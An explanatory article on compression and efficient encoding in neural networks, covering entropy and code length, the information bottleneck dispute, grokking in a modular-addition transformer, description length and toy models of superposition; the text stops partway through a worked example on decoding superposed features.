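# Compression and Efficient Encoding in Neural Network Representations

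## What it means for a network to compress

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers. An automatic procedure called training adjusts these numbers until the program does its task well. Neural networks recognise images, translate text and run chatbots. A network has a limited number of adjustable numbers, and it can hold a limited number of intermediate results while it works on an input. Yet a large language model can recall many facts and respond to many properties of a text. Researchers who study compression in neural networks investigate how all of this fits, why training might favour compact arrangements, and how tight storage affects the recall of facts.

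### Neurons, weights and layers

A small network can tell whether two switches are in different positions. Its inputs are $a$ and $b$, each 0 for off or 1 for on. Two neurons sit between the inputs and the output. A neuron multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function, which here replaces negative sums with zero. The first neuron computes $a + b$. The second computes $a + b - 1$, or zero if that is negative. The output is the first neuron's value minus twice the second's. With both switches off, the neurons give 0 and 0, so the output is 0. With one switch on, they give 1 and 0, so the output is 1. With both on, they give 2 and 1, so the output is 0.

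The two neurons form a layer. The list of numbers that a layer outputs for one input is its activation vector, here (2, 1) when both switches are on. The network has nine parameters: six weights and three constants, two of which are zero. Activation vectors change with the input, while the parameters stay fixed after training. Training usually starts from random parameters, then repeatedly measures the error on examples (the loss) and nudges each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss.

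A layer of $n$ neurons outputs $n$ numbers, so its activation vector is a point in $n$-dimensional space. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is French". Researchers often find that a network represents a feature as a single direction in this space, and that the activation vector moves further in that direction when the feature is more strongly present. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) treat this as a working approximation, since some features take the form of curved surfaces.

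### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. At each position in the text it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as a vector standing for the token at that position. The model then applies a stack of blocks, and each block adds two things to the stream:

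$$h' = h + \mathrm{Attn}(h), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h' + \mathrm{MLP}(h')$$

The attention part moves information between positions, for example from a name to a later pronoun. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a weight matrix to get a much longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each entry, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. The entries of the long middle vector are called neurons. After the last block, the model converts the stream into a probability for every possible next token.

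Every part only adds to the stream, so the stream at any point is the sum of the starting vector and everything earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel, with hundreds of dimensions in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An MLP layer typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. With a 1,000-dimensional stream, such a layer has 4,000 neurons and a total of 8 million weights in its two matrices.

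### Two things called compression

Compression can mean that, while a network runs, one of its layers represents more features than its activation vector has dimensions. The natural measure of this is features per dimension. Compression can also mean that a network permanently stores a lot of its training data in few parameters, which is naturally measured in bits per parameter.

A network can compress in one of these ways without the other. A designer could make the residual stream wide enough to give every feature its own dimension and still train the weights on more facts than they can store. A network with billions of weights and room to spare may still have to pass everything through one narrow layer. Evidence about one kind of compression is therefore not necessarily evidence about the other.

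### Bits, entropy and code length

To compare data with parameters one needs a unit that applies to both. Information theory, which Claude Shannon founded in the 1940s, supplies the bit: the information gained by ruling out half of the probability. An outcome with probability $p$ carries $\log_2(1/p)$ bits, so rare outcomes carry more than common ones. The average over all outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, is the entropy:

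$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

*A Visual Introduction to Information Theory* illustrates this with marbles drawn from an urn. If blue, grey, yellow and green are equally likely, the entropy is 2 bits, and the shortest way to record a draw is a two-digit code: 00, 01, 10 or 11. If blue instead has probability 1/2, grey 1/4, and yellow and green 1/8 each, the codes 1, 01, 001 and 000 need only 1.75 digits per draw on average, because the most common colour has the shortest code. This average equals the entropy, and no code that allows perfect recovery can have a lower one.

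The code length of some data is the number of bits needed to encode it using a given model. For a text, it is the sum of $-\log_2 p$ over all tokens, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to each token given the tokens before it. Language-model training minimises this quantity, apart from the choice of unit.

A model's loss on a token, measured in bits, is the length of the code needed to record that token using the model's probabilities, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Suppose the next token is one of ten town names and the model gives each a probability of 1/10. Encoding the right name then takes $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. (Training software usually works with natural logarithms and reports the same loss as 2.30; dividing by 0.693 gives bits.) If training raises the probability of the right town to 0.9, the code length falls to 0.15 bits. If the model gives most of the probability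 to a wrong town and only 0.01 to the right one, the code length rises to 6.64 bits.

Arithmetic coding turns these code lengths into an actual file. The encoder takes the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token that occurred, divides that slice in the same way for the next token, and so on. Three tokens, each chosen from ten equally likely options, leave a slice one thousandth wide. Identifying a slice that narrow takes about 9.97 bits, or roughly 3.32 per token, plus a little overhead. A decoder that runs the same model can retrace the divisions and recover the text exactly.

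Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proved that any efficient next-token predictor yields a compressor whose average excess over the entropy is at most 2 bits larger than the predictor's own, for a whole text of any length. The reverse holds for compressors that preserve alphabetical order, meaning that texts earlier in the ordering get earlier codes. For other compressors it can fail badly. If one-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert), as most cryptographers believe, then some data has a perfect, efficient compressor but no good efficient predictor.

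The decoder needs the model too, so a full measure of compression includes the size of the model. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023), in *Language Modeling Is Compression*, used Chinchilla 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress one gigabyte of Wikipedia text. The output was 8.3% of the original size, against 32.3% for the common compression program gzip. But the weights, at two bytes each, take up 140 gigabytes, and including them raised the figure to 14,008%. For a transformer with only 3.2 million parameters, trained on part of the same text, including the weights raised the figure from 17.0% to 17.7%. When the weights are counted, a very large model saves space only if it compresses a very large amount of data. A more lenient method counts the training program instead of the weights, because the receiver can repeat the training while decoding. Delétang and colleagues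 did not try this on their models because of the computation required.

### Lossless and lossy

Arithmetic coding is lossless, so the decoder recovers every character. Lossy compression, which most digital photographs use, accepts some error in return for a smaller file. Compression below the entropy must be lossy, because different originals then have to share a code and the decoder cannot tell them apart.

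The same arithmetic applies to facts stored in a network's weights. If 1,000 people each come from one of the ten towns at random, storing all their hometowns takes about 3,320 bits. A network with only 2,000 bits available for them could store about 600 exactly and nothing about the rest, or partial information about all of them, but it could not get every answer right. Researchers have measured how much information a parameter can store. If the towns followed a rule, the rule could be far shorter than the list, and storing it instead would lose nothing.

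### Three ways to encode objects in neurons

The number of bits limits what a code can do, but many different codes fit within the same limit. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, compares several using coloured shapes, an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe. There are four colours and four shapes, which make sixteen objects, and each neuron is either on or off.

Suppose there are sixteen objects, each with one of four colours and one of four shapes. A local code uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A compositional code uses eight, one per colour and one per shape, so a red square activates the red neuron and the square neuron. A dense code needs only four, because it gives each object its own arbitrary pattern of on and off neurons, and four neurons have $2^4 = 16$ patterns.

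| Code | Neurons for 16 objects | Objects that $n$ neurons can distinguish | With $n = 20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 16 | $n$ | 20 |
| Compositional, two properties | 8 | $(n/2)^2$ | 100 |
| Dense | 4 | $2^n$ | 1,048,576 |

The number of objects a compositional code can represent grows quickly with the number of properties. If each of $n$ neurons stands for an independent yes-or-no property, the code can represent $2^n$ objects, as many as a dense code. But it reaches that number only because the objects share properties, whereas a dense code can give each of a million unrelated objects its own pattern.

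Denser codes are harder for a later neuron to read by taking a weighted sum. From a local code, the neuron can pick out any set of objects, even "black circles and white triangles, but not black triangles or white circles". From a compositional code, it can pick out "red" or "square" but not that mixture, and from a dense code it generally cannot pick out even a colour. Denser codes are also worse at representing several objects at once. A local code represents a red circle and a blue square unambiguously, but a compositional code represents them exactly as it would a red square and a blue circle. In a dense code, two overlaid patterns may look like a third object.

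Olah argues that composition and density compete for the same supply of patterns. A compromise is possible when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs. Many combinations of features then almost never occur, so a network can use the patterns those combinations would have used to represent more features than it has dimensions. Researchers call this superposition.

### Efficient coding in the brain

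The idea that a nervous system might economise in this way is older than modern networks. Barlow (1961), in *Possible Principles Underlying the Transformations of Sensory Messages*, proposed that the relay stations between the sense organs and the brain recode their messages to remove redundancy while losing little information. Redundancy here is the fraction of a channel's capacity that a message leaves unused. Barlow worked through a relay with two input fibres and two output fibres, which has four possible input messages and 24 reversible ways to match them to outputs. In the two economical matchings, neither output fires for the most common input and both fire for the rarest.

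This saves impulses, but the number of cells may go up. Barlow noted that the sensory areas of the cortex have vastly more cells than incoming fibres, and speculated that a very few active cells, perhaps a single one, might represent a whole scene. Such a code is close to local, whereas a shortage of neurons would encourage dense packing. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field developed a related approach, sparse coding, which describes each input as a sum of a few elements from a large list. *From superposition to sparse codes* (Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues, 2025) connects sparse coding to present-day methods that recover sparse lists of features from the crowded activation vectors of language models.

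### Why training might produce compact codes

Researchers give three reasons for compression, each of which would explain something different. One is limited room. Elhage and colleagues calculate that, halfway through a 50-layer transformer, the earlier layers contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, and so do the later layers. The earlier neurons can pass information to the later ones only through the stream. The argument also assumes that the network has more useful features than dimensions, which a count of neurons does not establish.

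Another reason is the training objective. Since the loss is a code length, training rewards whatever shortens the description of the text, and a regularity that covers many cases shortens it a lot. A model that treats "San Francisco's most famous landmark" and "the orange bridge in SF" as the same thing can use what it has learned from one phrase to predict what follows the other. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) gives a similar explanation for why such shared features appear. However, the standard loss does not include the size of the weights, so it favours compact weights at most indirectly.

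The remaining reason concerns training. Many parameter settings may fit the same examples, some by memorising them and some by a rule, and the claim is that training tends to end up with the simpler ones. One argument is that simpler solutions occupy larger regions of parameter space. Around a good solution, the volume of settings whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the best shrinks roughly like $\epsilon^{\lambda}$ as $\epsilon$ decreases, where a smaller $\lambda$ means a simpler solution. At $\epsilon = 0.01$, going from $\lambda = 2$ to $\lambda = 1$ makes the region about a hundred times larger, other things being equal, and a search with some randomness should find large regions more easily. Some experiments also support the claim. Certain small networks first memorise their examples and then, much later and quite suddenly, begin to get new cases right. Beckmann and Queloz report that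 the network's description length typically falls as this happens, though this does not show that a preference for simplicity caused the change.

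## Does training itself compress? A small classifier and an addition table

Nobody knows what the simplest solution for a large model would look like, so it is hard to tell whether the model has settled on a simple one. Much of the argument has been about two small networks instead. One classifies 4,096 patterns, and researchers disagree about whether its activation vectors lose information about the input as training goes on. The other adds whole numbers. It memorised a table of answers before it learned a rule, which researchers have read from its weights and can compare with the table.

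### A fitting phase and a forgetting phase

The dispute about the classifier turns on mutual information, which measures in bits how much one variable reveals about another. For an input $X$ and the activation vector $T$ of some layer, it is

$$I(X;T) = H(X) - H(X \mid T)$$

where $H(X)$ is the entropy of the input and $H(X \mid T)$ is the entropy that remains for someone who already knows $T$. A useful layer has to carry information about the label $Y$, but most of the detail in $X$ usually has nothing to do with $Y$, and the layer could drop it. In 1999 Naftali Tishby and two colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem, the information bottleneck, which asks for the representation that minimises

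$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

$\beta$ is the largest number of extra bits about the input worth keeping to gain one more bit about the label.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, claimed that ordinary training ends up close to a solution of this problem, even though the training loss has no term for $I(X;T)$. Their classifier had 12 binary inputs, giving 4,096 equally likely patterns and 12 bits of input entropy. A fixed rule gave each pattern one of two labels, and the pattern determined the label almost completely (0.99 bits). A layer could therefore discard about 11 of the 12 bits and the network could still classify as well as possible. The layers narrowed from 12 neurons to 2, and each hidden neuron applied tanh, which maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate mutual information, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided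 that range into 30 equal bins and treated all values in a bin as the same.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 copies of the network from different random starting weights. For the first few hundred epochs (passes through the training data), the layers gained information about the label. Over the next several thousand, $I(X;T)$, their information about the input, fell. The paper attributes this fall to noise in stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, which estimates each change to the weights from a random batch of examples. Once the error is small, the random differences between batches outweigh the average change, and the weights wander among settings that fit about equally well. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued that this wandering erases irrelevant input detail, and that the erasure is largely why deep networks avoid overfitting (doing well on the training examples and badly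 on new ones). But when they trained on only 5% of the patterns, the layers also lost information about the label during this later phase, which fits poorly with their argument.

### The same network without tanh

Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, reran the experiment with the original code and got the same curves. Then they replaced tanh with the much more widely used ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. In the ReLU layers, $I(X;T)$ rose throughout training with no forgetting phase, and the network still did well on new patterns. Larger networks trained on images of handwritten digits showed the same contrast between tanh and ReLU under a different method of estimating mutual information.

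A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same input always produces the same activation vector. Unless two inputs produce the same vector, the vector identifies the input. With 4,096 patterns, the true mutual information would then stay at 12 bits throughout training. With continuous inputs it is generally infinite, because a real number of unlimited precision can carry unlimited information. A curve that rises and falls must then come from the bins or from noise that the researcher adds for the calculation, neither of which is part of the network.

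Saxe and colleagues showed how bins can produce the effect with a model of three neurons. An input drawn from a bell curve is multiplied by one weight and passed through tanh, and the result falls into one of 30 bins. If the weight is tiny, all the values land in a few bins near zero, so the measured information is low. A moderate weight spreads the values over more bins, which raises the measured information. A very large weight pushes nearly every value to −1 or 1, so almost all of them fall into two bins and the measured information drops to about 1 bit. Yet for any non-zero weight, the unbinned value still determines the input exactly. Training tends to enlarge the weights of a tanh network when they start small, so the measured information rises and then falls. ReLU has no upper limit, so larger weights keep spreading the positive values over more bins.

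Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the noise explanation. When they computed each weight update from the whole dataset, which removes the randomness, tanh networks compressed just as much. Compression also didn't reliably accompany good performance on new data. A tanh network trained on 30% of the patterns compressed and overfitted, while some networks with no non-linearity generalised well without compressing. One experiment was consistent with the intuition that learning involves ignoring things. In it, 30 inputs mattered and 70 were pure noise, and the network's information about the noise inputs fell even as its total information about the input rose. But this happened during fitting, with no separate compression phase afterwards.

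*The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) connects the compression measured in the original curves to clustering, in which activation vectors bunch together. Clustering changes the geometry of a layer and may well be useful, but it need not destroy any information.

Nothnagel and Geiger (2026), in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, avoided the problem by training networks whose relevant hidden neurons output only 0 or 1, which makes mutual information finite. Even then, 10,000 test images give a reliable estimate only for layers of about ten neurons. Across 375 such networks, $I(X;T)$ usually ended at least 25% below its maximum. In the plotted runs, though, the maximum came at the first epoch, before the network had fitted anything, which does not quite match the original two-phase account. Compression had no consistent link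 to accuracy. On the same handwritten digits, more compressed layers went with higher accuracy in one architecture (rank correlation of −0.76 between retained information and accuracy) and with lower accuracy in another (+0.78). Nothnagel and Geiger suggest that a layer can lose bits by dropping irrelevant detail or by becoming useless for the task, and $I(X;T)$ alone does not distinguish the two.

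Late compression is common in networks where researchers can measure it properly, but the claim that it explains generalisation does not hold in general. The original argument also has a gap that better estimates would not close. A network that has memorised every training label could have a final hidden layer that carries only the label, about 1 bit, and so look perfectly compressed, while all the memorised detail would be in the weights. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, proved that the correction the bottleneck theory needs for this case is at most the average number of bits needed to write down the weights. That makes the size of the weights' description the more basic quantity, and the addition network is the best-understood example of how it can change.

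### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 100 + 20 is 7 modulo 113. The numbers 0 to 112 form 113 × 113 = 12,769 ordered pairs. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons on 30% of these sums, about 3,831, and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training sum right but nearly all the unseen sums wrong, and it stayed that way for thousands of epochs. After around 10,000 epochs, its accuracy on the unseen sums climbed to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had earlier reported such late jumps and named them grokking.

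Nanda and colleagues worked out from the weights what the network had learned. It places each number on a circle, at an angle proportional to the number, and it does so for several circles at once. On circle $k$ the first number, $a$, sits at the angle $u = 2\pi k a/113$, and the network represents it by the cosine and sine of that angle. The second number, $b$, sits at $v = 2\pi k b/113$. The attention and MLP layers then combine the two using

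$$\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$$

$$\sin(u+v) = \sin u \cos v + \cos u \sin v$$

This amounts to rotating by $u$ and then by $v$. To score a candidate answer $c$, which sits at the angle $z = 2\pi k c/113$, the output weights rotate back by $z$:

$$\cos(u+v-z) = \cos(u+v)\cos z + \sin(u+v)\sin z$$

The score is 1 when $c$ is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. The network adds these scores over its circles.

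One circle would be enough in exact arithmetic, but the right answer's lead can be tiny. For 100 + 20 on the circle $k = 14$, the right answer, 7, scores 1, and the wrong answer 15 scores 0.998. The network Nanda and colleagues studied in most detail uses five frequencies, $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. With equal weight on each, 7 scores 5 and 15 scores 1.4, because 15 lands far from the correct angle on two of the circles.

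The evidence that the network uses this rule is unusually good for work of this kind. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output increased the loss significantly. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the rest of the output was slightly harmful. However, *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) reports that Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found that some transformers use this "Clock" method while others use a different circular method, which the researchers named "Pizza".

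### The table and the rule in bits

An answer between 0 and 112 takes $\log_2 113 \approx 6.8$ bits to store if nothing is known about it. The training table therefore takes about 3,831 × 6.8 ≈ 26,100 bits, assuming the reader already has the list of questions. For a reader who knows trigonometry, the rule takes under 100 bits. That total includes 22 bits to pick five frequencies out of the 56 distinct ones, 7 bits to state the modulus, and some allowance for the strength of each frequency.

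That comparison somewhat understates the size of the rule, because the network has no built-in cosine. It has to store a cosine and a sine for each of 113 numbers on five circles, which takes 1,130 values for the inputs and another 1,130 to score the answers. At 8 bits per value (an arbitrary but reasonable precision), this comes to about 18,000 bits, before counting the weights that do the multiplication. The rule therefore saves only a modest number of bits over the training table at this size. The saving grows with the modulus $p$, because a full table has $p^2$ entries while the circles need a number of values proportional to $p$. *Grokking as Relational Abstraction Learning in Modular Arithmetic Transformers* (2026) explains grokking by this scaling, though it acknowledges that its measure of complexity, the count of active weights, may be loose. The rule also gives answers for the 8,938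 sums that the training table leaves out.

Something other than limited capacity must have pushed the network towards the rule. The network has roughly 225,000 weights, so memorising the training table would take about 0.12 bits per weight, far less than networks can hold. Networks that do run out of capacity also shift from memorising to generalising, but that is a separate experiment.

### Why weight decay favours the rule

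Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step. Without it, or some other form of regularisation, the network never grokked. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain why. Weight decay amounts to minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ is the ordinary loss, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squared weights and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. A network that already gets every training example right can still lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{fit}}$ by making its answers more confident, and it does that by enlarging the weights behind them. The penalty pushes the other way. If two mechanisms inside the network both give the right answers, the one that produces more confidence for the same total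 of squared weights comes out ahead. Varma and colleagues call this efficiency.

A memorising mechanism needs further adjustments for nearly every example it stores, so its efficiency falls as the training set grows. The rule already covers new examples, so its efficiency stays the same. The table should therefore be more efficient for small training sets and the rule for large ones, with a critical dataset size in between at which they are equally efficient. Explaining the delay in grokking requires one further assumption, that gradient descent finds the table faster than the rule. In a simplified simulation, Varma and colleagues got the delayed jump when the rule was both slower to learn and more efficient. The delay disappeared when the two were learned at equal speeds, and the network never generalised when the rule was less efficient.

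The theory made predictions that nobody had tested. One was that a network that has grokked should return to memorising if it is trained further on fewer examples than the critical size, even though it has seen nothing new. Varma and colleagues found this and called it ungrokking. With training sets near the critical size, they also found networks that improved late but only partly, in one case to 83% accuracy on unseen sums. The theory also implies that the critical size should not depend on the strength of the weight decay, as long as there is some. Because ungrokking was predicted before it was observed, it supports the theory much more strongly than a fit to existing curves would have.

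Nanda and colleagues also tracked the competition directly by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies and how well it did without them. The network memorised up to about epoch 1,400. From then until epoch 9,400, the rule developed steadily while test accuracy stayed poor. The test loss dropped suddenly only at the end of this gradual process, between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

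Weight decay penalises large weights rather than the number of bits needed to describe them, and a network can have small weights that take many digits to write down. In this task, however, each memorised example adds to both the size of the weights and the number of bits. Barez and colleagues also note that researchers can induce or eliminate grokking by changing the size of the initial weights, so the delay before the network generalises depends partly on those weights.

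### Measuring the description length of a network

Several groups have tried to measure the bits more directly. *Grokking as Compression* (2023) tracked a measure of complexity in networks learning addition modulo 31 and found that it fell steadily between memorisation and generalisation. *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024) applied lossy compression to the weights of networks learning modular multiplication. Complexity rose as the network memorised and fell sharply as it generalised. Without regularisation, complexity stayed high and the network never generalised.

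These measurements follow the minimum description length tradition, which judges a model by the bits needed to describe it plus the bits needed to describe the data given the model. Millions of weights are awkward to encode compactly, so Yang and colleagues use a method that doesn't require encoding them. The network receives the training examples in blocks and predicts the labels in each block before training on it. In the addition task, a network that only memorised would need at least 6.8 bits on average to encode the answer to each new sum, however many sums it had already seen, while a network that found the rule would need that many only until it did so. The regret is the total number of bits needed to encode the labels using these predictions, minus the number needed using the final network. Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the average regret is at least the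 description length of the trained weights, measured against the range of weights that the same training procedure could have produced. The conditions can fail if the network fits badly, or if it memorises so strongly that its weights reveal the labels.

Across 540 image classifiers, the regret correlated at 0.92 with the gap between training loss and test loss, compared with 0.84 for the best measure based on the information bottleneck. Yang and colleagues have not tried the regret on transformers or language.

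Singular learning theory approaches the same quantity through geometry. Its measure is the exponent $\lambda$ from the earlier argument about the volume of good parameter settings, known as the learning coefficient. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025), in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, proved that, for data the model class can represent exactly, there is a code for the model and $n$ examples together that exceeds the ideal length by about $\lambda \log n$. With a million examples, each unit of $\lambda$ costs about 20 bits. If every parameter mattered independently, $\lambda$ would be half the number of parameters. In neural networks it is smaller, because many changes to the weights make no difference. The same reasoning suggests that the precision needed per weight, in bits, is roughly

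$$\frac{\lambda}{d}\,\log_2\frac{1}{\epsilon}$$

for a network with $d$ parameters and a tolerated loss increase of $\epsilon$. This last step is a heuristic argument rather than a proof, so it needed a test.

### From these networks to language models

Urdshals and colleagues ran that test on Pythia, a family of language models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with public checkpoints from throughout training. They rounded the weights to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large part of training, the number of values a model needed rose linearly with its estimated $\lambda$. Later checkpoints in that stretch had a higher $\lambda$ and tolerated less rounding, so the weights became less compressible, whereas those of the addition network became more compressible.

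This is not surprising given what the models had to learn. The addition network trained on the same 3,831 examples thousands of times, under strong weight decay, and one short rule accounted for all of them. A language model usually sees most of its text only once or a few times, and much of that text states facts that follow from no rule, such as who was born where. A better model of such data has to contain more information. Grokking does occur outside arithmetic, as Barez and colleagues report, and a large model may well replace a table with a rule for a particular skill while the total information in its weights keeps growing. But nobody can detect this from a single number for the whole model, and Nanda and colleagues warn that their method took a lot of manual work even for one small network with one task.

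*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) reports the classifier's two phases in a language model with 7 billion parameters, which first gained information about its outputs during pretraining and then lost information about its inputs, moving towards the bottleneck's theoretical limit. Another model completed the first phase but did not approach the limit. The result depends on accurately estimating mutual information in very long activation vectors, which is where the earlier work went wrong. If the result is correct, it is still compatible with the Pythia result, because a model can keep less of each input in its activation vectors while its weights store more about the training data as a whole.

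## Five features in two dimensions

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. A layer of two neurons that receives five features can therefore represent two of them along perpendicular directions and drop the rest, or it can use superposition to represent more than two along overlapping directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained networks small enough that the results can be drawn, and found that the outcome depends mainly on how sparse the features are.

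### The toy model

The input is a list of five numbers, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_5)$, and each number is the strength of one feature. Each $x_i$ is zero with probability $S$, the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the five numbers into two and then reconstructs the five:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b) = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x + b)$$

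$W$ is a grid of weights with two rows and five columns. Its column $W_i$ is the direction that feature $i$ adds to the hidden vector $h$. Multiplying by $W^\top$, the same grid turned on its side, measures how far $h$ points along each of the five directions. The bias $b$ adds a constant to each reading before the ReLU acts on it. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by importance:

$$L = \sum_x \sum_i I_i\,(x_i - x'_i)^2$$

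The importance $I_i$ sets how much errors on feature $i$ count, because some properties of an image or text matter more to a task than others.

When features are dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network gives the two most important features perpendicular directions and drops the other three. At 80% sparsity it represents four features, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions, and drops only the least important. At 90% it represents all five, and their directions form a pentagon. Without the ReLU, the network represents only as many features as it has dimensions, however sparse they are.

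Opposite pairs are the easiest to understand. If $W_2 = -W_1$ and only feature 1 is active, at strength 1, the reading for feature 1 is 1 and the reading for feature 2 is −1. ReLU turns the −1 into zero, so both outputs are right. One dimension can hold two features without error if they are never active together.

### The pentagon with one active feature

Five features can be arranged in two dimensions as a pentagon, using vectors of length 1 spaced 72 degrees apart. The overlap between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0.31 for neighbours and −0.81 for vectors 144 degrees apart. ReLU alone does not remove the positive overlap between neighbours. The table shows the result for an input in which only feature 1 is active, at strength 1.

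| Step | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, $W^\top W x$ | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| With rescaled weights and bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The bias cancels the false readings of the two neighbours but also takes 0.31 off the correct one, which rescaling restores. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* that multiplying $W$ by $\sqrt{\alpha}$ and $b$ by $\alpha$ multiplies the output by $\alpha$. Here $\alpha$ must be 1/0.69, or about 1.45, so the directions grow to a length of 1.20 and the bias becomes −0.45.

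This works perfectly only at strength 1. A feature at strength 0.5 comes out as 0.28, and anything weaker than 0.31 comes out as zero. A smaller bias would preserve more weak signals but let through some false readings. Elhage and colleagues report that their trained pentagons have a slight negative bias and directions somewhat longer than 1, which looks like a compromise between the two errors.

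### The pentagon with two active features

Suppose that neighbouring features 1 and 2 are both active at strength 1. With the rescaled weights, the network outputs 1.45 for each of them and zero for the other three. The right features are active in the output, but their values are 45% too high.

Reconstruction is much worse when features 1 and 3 are active together. Their directions are 144 degrees apart, so each lowers the other's reading, and both outputs are zero. Feature 2, which lies between them, comes out as 0.45 even though it is absent. The two active directions add up to $0.62\,W_2$, which is the same hidden vector that feature 2 alone would produce at strength 0.62, so no decoder could distinguish the two inputs.

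These errors are interference, and sparsity makes them rarer but not smaller. If each of five features is active 20% of the time, independently of the others, 26% of inputs contain two or more active features. At 10% the share is 8%, and at 1% it is 0.1%. When a network trained on sparse features represents more features, it does slightly better on many inputs but makes a large error on a few.

### Why the ReLU matters so much

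The loss shows the trade directly. For a network without a ReLU, and with equally important features, it is roughly

$$\sum_i \left(1 - \lVert W_i\rVert^2\right)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2$$

The first sum is the loss from features that the network represents weakly or not at all, and the second is the loss from interference. If the network represents two features in perpendicular directions and drops the other three, the total loss is 3. If it represents all five as unit vectors pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, the first sum is 0, but the squared overlaps add up to 7.5. Shortening these vectors lowers the total to 3 at best, so representing all five features is no better than dropping three.

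With a ReLU, negative overlaps cause no error when only one feature is active. In the pentagon, only the overlaps between neighbours then cause error, and their squares add up to 0.95. The bias can remove this error as well. Elhage and colleagues compare the result to the Thomson problem, in which electric charges on a sphere push one another as far apart as they can.

### Two fifths of a dimension each

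To measure how much room each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define its dimensionality as

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert W_i\rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat W_i \cdot W_j)^2}$$

where $\hat W_i$ is $W_i$ rescaled to length 1. The denominator counts how many features share the direction, and it includes feature $i$ itself. In an opposite pair it is $1 + 1$, so each feature gets half a dimension. In the pentagon it is

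$$1 + 2(0.31)^2 + 2(-0.81)^2 = 2.5$$

so each feature gets 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension, and the five together use up exactly two dimensions. Some researchers call the same quantity feature capacity, but it describes only geometry. It does not count bits or measure how accurately a decoder can recover the feature.

In a larger network, with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the dimensionalities cluster at a few fractions as sparsity rises. The most common is 1/2, for opposite pairs. Others are 3/4 for tetrahedra, 2/3 for triangles and 2/5 for pentagons. These shapes mostly occupy perpendicular subspaces, so features in different shapes do not interfere with each other.

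The best arrangement can change abruptly. If one of the five features in a pentagon gradually becomes sparser than the others, its neighbours move closer to it. When it is about 2.5 times rarer than they are, the best arrangement switches to two pairs of opposite features, and the rare feature is no longer represented. Correlations between features also affect the arrangement. Features that tend to occur together end up at right angles where there is room, while features that never occur together end up opposite each other, where they do no harm.

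Elhage and colleagues suspect that the tidy shapes are at least partly specific to their model. I see no reason to expect pentagons in a language model, because its features differ in importance and are often correlated.

 The trade between representing more features and suffering more interference is the part more likely to carry over.

### What a decoder can recover

Whether a feature counts as stored depends on how one tries to read it. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the field, work through two features in a single dimension. Each feature is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, and the hidden value is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder reads the first feature as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and the second as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. It fails only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$. The share of each feature's variance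 that it explains is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}$$

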